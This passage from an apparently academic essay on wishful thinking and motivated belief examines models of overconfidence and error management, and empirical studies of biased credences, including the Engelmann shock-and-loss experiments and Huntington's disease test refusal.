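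- If he is weaker, he will claim it half the time. She then wins the fight and gains r − c. Otherwise she gets r without a fight.

Claiming the prize is therefore worth about

½(−c) + ¼(r − c) + ¼r = r/2 − 3c/4

This is positive when r is more than 1.5 times c. If r is 4 and c is 2, claiming is worth 0.5 and walking away is worth 0. An unbiased individual walks away because her rival looks stronger, while an overconfident one thinks she is stronger and claims the prize.

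But the unbiased individual's mistake is to claim the prize only when she thinks she would win. If she compared expected payoffs, she would claim it too, without overestimating her strength. Johnson and Fowler accept that accurate individuals with suitable attitudes to risk could behave the same way as overconfident ones. They suggest that natural selection may have produced overconfidence because it is simpler than calculating these payoffs. That is plausible, but their model doesn't include the effort of calculating, so it can't show that overconfidence would beat a better decision rule.

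In Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfident individuals gain nothing by impressing others, because nobody can see how confident a rival is, and confidence doesn't make them stronger. If rivals could detect doubt, or if doubt weakened a fighter as it does James's climber, it might not be enough to act confident without being confident. Johnson and Fowler quote the biologist Robert Trivers's suggestion that people deceive themselves to deceive others better.

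### False alarms

Error-management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed, starts from the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others. Someone on a path hears a rustle in the grass, and on her evidence there is a 0.02 chance that it is a snake. Jumping back when there is no snake would lose her 1 unit of utility, and staying put beside a snake would lose her 100. She should jump if her credence in a snake is above 1/101, or about 0.01. She should therefore jump here, although 98% of jumps made on such evidence will be unnecessary.

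She can do this with an accurate credence of 0.02. If she could jump only when she thought a snake more likely than not, she would need to exaggerate the probability, for example by multiplying the odds by 100, which would raise her credence to 0.67. An observer who saw only the jump couldn't tell whether her credence was accurate or exaggerated.

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) find in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* that when one kind of mistake is more harmful than another, people make the more harmful kind less often and the less harmful kind more often. In their model, a cognitive bias can also distort how beliefs evolve, but beliefs often still move in the right direction unless the bias is strong. They conclude that the effects of biased thinking on behaviour may be hard to detect.

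Exaggerating a belief does more harm when the person also uses it for other decisions. With a credence of 0.67 that there is a snake, the walker might give up a useful path, or pay 30 for snake-proof boots that save her 100 if there is one. At a credence of 0.02, the boots are worth only 2 to her. If she keeps her credence at 0.02 and lowers only her threshold for jumping, she will jump just as readily and won't buy the boots.

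## Checking the models against how people behave

Apparent optimism can come from accurate credences, as can the walker's jump at a rustle in the grass. Most people say they drive better than average, and the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra pointed out in 2011 that unbiased people could say the same. Suppose a third of drivers are bad, a third middling and a third good, with accident probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Six drivers in ten will have no accident, and by Bayes' rule each of those six should have a credence of about 0.56 that she is in the best third.

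Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing who gains from which answer. People who want different things to be true then have the same information on average.

### Opposite stakes in the same price

Mayraz (2011), in a paper also titled *Wishful Thinking*, showed people charts of a financial asset's past prices and asked them to predict a later price. He paid them for accuracy. He also gave each person an award that did not depend on their prediction. The award rose with the later price for some people and fell with it for others. Those who gained from high prices predicted significantly higher prices than those who gained from low ones.

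A cautious person with accurate credences would have done the opposite. Suppose high and low prices are equally likely, she gets 10 if the price is high and nothing if it is low, and a correct prediction earns her 1 more. Predicting a high price leaves her with 11 or 0, while predicting a low price leaves her with 10 or 1, which is safer. Someone who enjoyed risk would predict a high price, so a taste for risk could produce the same result as wishful thinking, but only if such people were common in the experiment.

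The bias was smaller when the chart left less uncertainty, and it did not depend on how much Mayraz paid for accuracy. Both results fit his model, in which a person's interests affect beliefs as extra evidence would. The second is hard to reconcile with Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which agents become more realistic as the losses from mistakes grow.

Other studies have not consistently found this effect. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mayraz's result did not replicate in a later study by Samir Huseynov, Mykel Taylor and Charles Martinez, who found apparent pessimism instead. Alexander Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. A 2007 meta-analysis by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found that people tend to predict the outcome they want, but found no effect of desire on their confidence or stated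 probabilities.

This last result is a problem for Rigoli's model. He measures confidence by how much the expected value of accepting one hypothesis exceeds that of accepting the other, so making a belief more attractive should also make people more confident in it. Rigoli finds the evidence for motivated belief compelling but says the debate is far from settled.

Mayraz also cites older evidence from outside the laboratory, a 1968 study by Robert Knox and James Inkster, which found that people at a racecourse became more confident in a horse after committing to a bet on it. A taste for risk would explain why people bet, but not why committing to a bet changes their opinion of the horse. They may have become more confident because they wanted the money, as Mayraz suggests, or because they wanted to feel they had chosen well.

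### Electric shocks and lost money

Engelmann and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had found so little because they gave people something to hope for but nothing to fear. In their first experiment, a striped pattern appeared on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and participants had to say whether it leaned left or right. If it leaned in the direction designated as dangerous, there was a one-in-three chance of a painful electric shock a few seconds later. The answer had no effect on the shock, and the dangerous direction changed during the experiment, so a habit of answering "left" would not affect the results.

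Participants identified 72.3% of safe patterns correctly and 68.6% of dangerous ones. Four more experiments replaced the shock with money:

| Experiment | People | Task | What they could lose | Accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Direction of one pattern | Comfort (a shock) | 4 points |
| 2 | 221 | Direction of one pattern | £0.10 or £5 | 17 points |
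| 3 | 426 | Overall direction of eight patterns | £1 | 4 points |
| 4 | 407 | Majority colour of 100 dots | £1 | 8 points |
| 5, losses | 300 | Direction of one pattern | £0.50 | 14 points |
| 5, gains | 300 | Direction of one pattern | A possible gain of £0.50 | −5 points |

Across the first four experiments, average accuracy was 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for dangerous ones. Since guessing would give 50%, the threat removed almost a third of the participants' advantage over guessing. The effect was larger for patterns that were harder to identify.

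Fear did more than make people's answers more random. In experiments 2 and 4, participants also did some rounds in which they could not lose anything. They were more accurate on safe patterns, and less accurate on dangerous ones, than in those rounds. Randomness alone would not have improved their accuracy on safe patterns. The wishful thinking also doesn't seem to depend on participants believing that their answers caused the losses. When Engelmann and colleagues asked afterwards, 81% knew that they didn't, and these people showed about as much wishful thinking as the rest.

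The first experiment also collected credences. On average, participants had a credence of 48.6% that they had just seen a dangerous pattern, and half of the patterns were dangerous. An agent who conditionalizes may be wrong about many individual patterns, but her credences should average 50%. The gap is statistically significant but small.

Engelmann and colleagues started from a model like Brunnermeier and Parker's, with an added mental cost of distorting beliefs. It gives the amount of wishful thinking as

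2σqZ/(M + 2λ)

where Z is how bad the shock or loss is, q is its chance after a dangerous pattern, σ is how much the person minds expecting it, M is the prize for accuracy and λ is the mental cost. A larger prize should therefore reduce wishful thinking, and a larger loss should increase it.

Neither prediction fit the results well. Engelmann and colleagues raised the prize by a factor of 20 in the first experiment, 80 in the second and 200 in the third. Participants took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but were no more accurate and no less wishful. In the second experiment, wishful thinking reduced participants' expected prize by about £0.87, or roughly ten minutes' pay.

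The model could still fit this result if λ were so large that M hardly mattered. But whatever λ is, the formula makes wishful thinking proportional to Z, so a loss of £5 should have produced far more of it than a loss of £0.10. The difference was only 2.7 points and could have been due to chance. The exponential tilt has the same problem, because it also depends on how much is at stake. In defence of both models, people may not have felt the larger loss as close to 50 times worse. Their average anxiety rose only from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, and each loss took a fifth of the money they had been given at the start.

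Engelmann and colleagues propose that people can distort a belief freely up to a limit that depends on how ambiguous the evidence is, but no further. This resembles Burgh and Melo's model of censored beliefs, in which the size of a prize also makes no difference. It also fits the fourth experiment, where participants could improve their accuracy by counting the dots. Those who said they sometimes counted showed less wishful thinking when the prize was larger. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant wishful thinking. Paying for accuracy seems to help only when it leads people to get better evidence.

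In the fifth experiment, one group started with £16 and lost £0.50 for each dangerous pattern, while the other started with nothing and gained £0.50 for each lucky one. Both groups could earn the same amounts, but the first was wishful and the second was slightly pessimistic. Engelmann and colleagues think the difference is probably due to anxiety, which was higher in the first group.

Attitudes to risk may also have contributed. As in Mayraz's experiment, a cautious participant who hoped for a gain could protect herself by answering that she had not seen a lucky pattern. The pessimism was small and not significant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking, which supports this explanation. People are often more willing to take risks when they face losses, which could explain some of the apparent optimism in the other group. Attitudes to risk explain the first experiment less naturally,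 since a cash prize does not obviously make up for an electric shock.

### Good news and bad news

Experiments on whether people give good news more weight than bad can help to show whether they tilt after every observation or only once.

In 2011 Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked people to estimate their chances of suffering various misfortunes, told them how common each one was, and asked them to estimate again. When the news was better than they had expected, people changed their estimates more than when it was worse.

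Critics including Punit Shah and Adam Harris replied in 2016 that people who follow Bayes' rule could produce this result. Suppose a woman thinks that 40% of people get a certain disease, but that her own risk is only 20% because she has never smoked. She then learns that the true figure for the population is 30%. This is good news, and if her reason for thinking herself safer than average is as strong as before, her estimate of her own risk should fall to about 14%. But the experimenter compares 30% with her original estimate of 20%, counts the figure as bad news, and records that she failed to raise her estimate.

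The opposite mistake occurs with people who think they are at greater risk than average. The two mistakes cancel out only if these people are as common as those who think they are at lower risk, and for most misfortunes they probably aren't. In 2022 Jason Burton and colleagues found the same asymmetry for events that were neither good nor bad, where people had nothing to be optimistic about.

Results from other methods are mixed. Kai Barron found no asymmetry when the news concerned people's chances of winning money. Markus Möbius and colleagues found one when the news concerned people's ability, but Engelmann and colleagues, citing a 2022 review by Christoph Drobner, say that follow-up studies disagree. Drobner's own experiment suggests one reason. His participants favoured good news about their intelligence test results if they didn't expect to learn the truth, but not if they expected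 to learn it soon.

That would make sense for an agent who weighs comfort against disappointment, though neither the exponential tilt nor Brunnermeier and Parker's model includes disappointment. The evidence that people discount bad news is too weak to support the model in which they tilt their beliefs after every observation, at least when only money is at stake.

### Refusing a perfect test

Huntington's disease is an incurable, inherited brain disorder that usually appears between ages 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene. Since 1993, people have been able to find out for certain whether they carry it by taking a blood test, for which the laboratory charges only $200 to $300.

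Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used a study that followed 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada for up to ten years. None had taken the test when they joined. During the study, about 7% took it, and only about 5% did so before showing any signs of the disease.

The result would have been useful to them, since people who know they carry the gene are more likely to retire early and reorganize their finances. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012) found that people who expect shorter lives because of the disease also complete less education and job training.

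Refusing the test does not by itself show wishful thinking, because someone with accurate credences may prefer not to know, as did the patient who slept well with a credence of 0.1. People might also refuse for practical reasons, such as fear of losing insurance. But Canadians, who have less reason to worry about insurance, were only slightly more likely to take the test than Americans (7% against 5%). Only 20% of participants said the price was an important reason for not taking it, while 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty.

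The participants' beliefs are better evidence of wishful thinking. Doctors examined the participants regularly for signs of the disease, and participants separately estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. Those with few signs gave an average estimate of about 40%, not far below the correct figure of about 50%. But when the doctors saw unmistakable signs and were at least 99% sure, the average estimate was only 52%, and 11% of these participants said they had no chance of carrying the gene.

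Ignorance may explain part of this, because the doctors did not tell participants what they had found. Oster and colleagues allowed for that ignorance by estimating how often people notice such signs in themselves, and the participants still looked far too optimistic. An increase of 10 percentage points in the actual risk went with an increase of only about 1 point in the reported risk. The disease can impair thinking, but participants with mild signs, who were unlikely to be confused, also failed to revise their estimates.

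A fixed tilt can't explain these numbers. A tilt that lowers a credence of 0.5 to 0.4 divides the odds of carrying the gene by 1.5, which would lower a credence of 0.99 only to about 0.985, not to 0.52. The reports look more like those of people who explain away each new sign as it appears, as in Caplin and Leahy's model of misread signals, or who never notice the signs.

Participants also made choices closer to those of healthy people than their risk would suggest. Oster and colleagues compared them with people who knew from testing that they did not carry the gene. Even untested participants with a risk above 90% did not differ significantly from this comparison group in their rates of pregnancy, divorce, financial change or change in leisure activities. The estimates for this high-risk group are imprecise, however, so moderate differences could have gone undetected. The high-risk group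 was more likely to retire in a given year than the comparison group, by about 3 percentage points, and people who were sure they carried the gene were about 6 points more likely.

Someone with accurate credences might also live as if she were healthy when her risk is 90%, but only if planning for an illness she doesn't have would be at least nine times as harmful as failing to plan for one she does have. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, and asked the same about having children. Opinion was fairly evenly divided, which gives no sign of such a large difference in harm, though the survey didn't ask how strongly people felt.

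To explain the refusals, Oster and colleagues adapt Brunnermeier and Parker's model. In the original, agents trust their own optimistic credences and so have no reason to avoid the truth. In the adapted version, a person first decides about the test using her actual risk, and adopts an optimistic credence only if she refuses it. Let p be her risk, Ω the harm from living as if healthy when she is not, δ the weight she gives to anticipation, and C the cost of the test. Unless her risk is very high, the test is worth

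p(Ω − δ) − C

If p is 0.5 and Ω is 0.9, a free test is worth 0.45 to someone who doesn't care about anticipation. To someone with δ at 0.8, it is worth only 0.05, so a small inconvenience would deter her. Someone with δ above 0.9 would refuse even a free test.

The model also helps to explain why people take the test once they have accepted that they are ill. About 30% of participants who acknowledged symptoms had taken it, as had 75% of a similar group in another study. These people no longer had any hope of being healthy to protect, and a positive result could serve as proof for a disability claim. But the model predicts beliefs that are too extreme. With the numbers above and equal harm from either mistake, it predicts that an untested person would be certain she was healthy until her actual risk reached about 92%, though few participants were that confident.

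People are more willing to take tests when they can act on the results. Oster and colleagues cite studies in which about 60% of people with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer and about 40% of those with a family history of colon cancer took a genetic test. Yet in Rebecca Thornton's study in Malawi, 20% of people did not collect their HIV test results even though she would have paid them to.

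### Whether optimism improves performance

In all of these studies, people's beliefs had no effect on the facts they were about. To find out whether optimism helps people succeed, experimenters have to change people's expectations without changing their ability. Comparing optimists with pessimists isn't enough. A student who expects to pass an exam may know that she has studied hard, so her confidence could predict her result without improving it.

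Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore began a series of experiments, published in 2015, by testing when people recommend optimism. Participants thought someone should be more optimistic when carrying out a decision than when making it, and they expected optimism to help more when the person had a lot of influence over the result. So people seem to distinguish the climber, whose confidence could help him jump, from the patient waiting for his scan result.

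Tenney and colleagues then made some people more optimistic than others about a task and asked other participants to predict how much this would improve performance. In one task, people searched for the character Waldo in crowded pictures. The optimists persisted longer, but their performance did not improve as much as the other participants had predicted.

Persistence helps only when more effort produces better results, as it did for the participants who counted dots in Engelmann and colleagues' fourth experiment. Persistence also takes time that a less hopeful person might spend on something more useful.

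An agent who overestimates how much optimism helps will also choose the wrong credence. James's climber settled on 0.8 because he thought that a credence of x gave him a chance of 0.4 + 0.5x. If the chance is really 0.4 + 0.2x, a credence of 0.8 gives him a chance of only 0.56, and the credence that would make itself true is 0.5. Practising over a shallow ditch, he would soon notice that he fell in more often than he expected, but over a deep gap the first fall might kill him.

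Confidence can also have a negative effect. In a 1986 study, Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described "defensive pessimists", who expect the worst and use the anxiety to prepare. Encouraging them before a test made them do worse. For them, the response function slopes downwards, as it does for the employee whose boss dislikes confidence.

A large field experiment in American secondary schools by David Yeager and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of a related belief, that people can develop their intellectual abilities. Some students took an online course of less than an hour that taught this belief. Among lower-achieving students, the course raised average grades by about 0.1 of a grade point. It is only indirect evidence about optimism, because the course encouraged students to believe that effort would help, not that they would succeed whatever they did. The benefit was real but much smaller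 than in Leap, where Bob can make success certain just by being certain of it.
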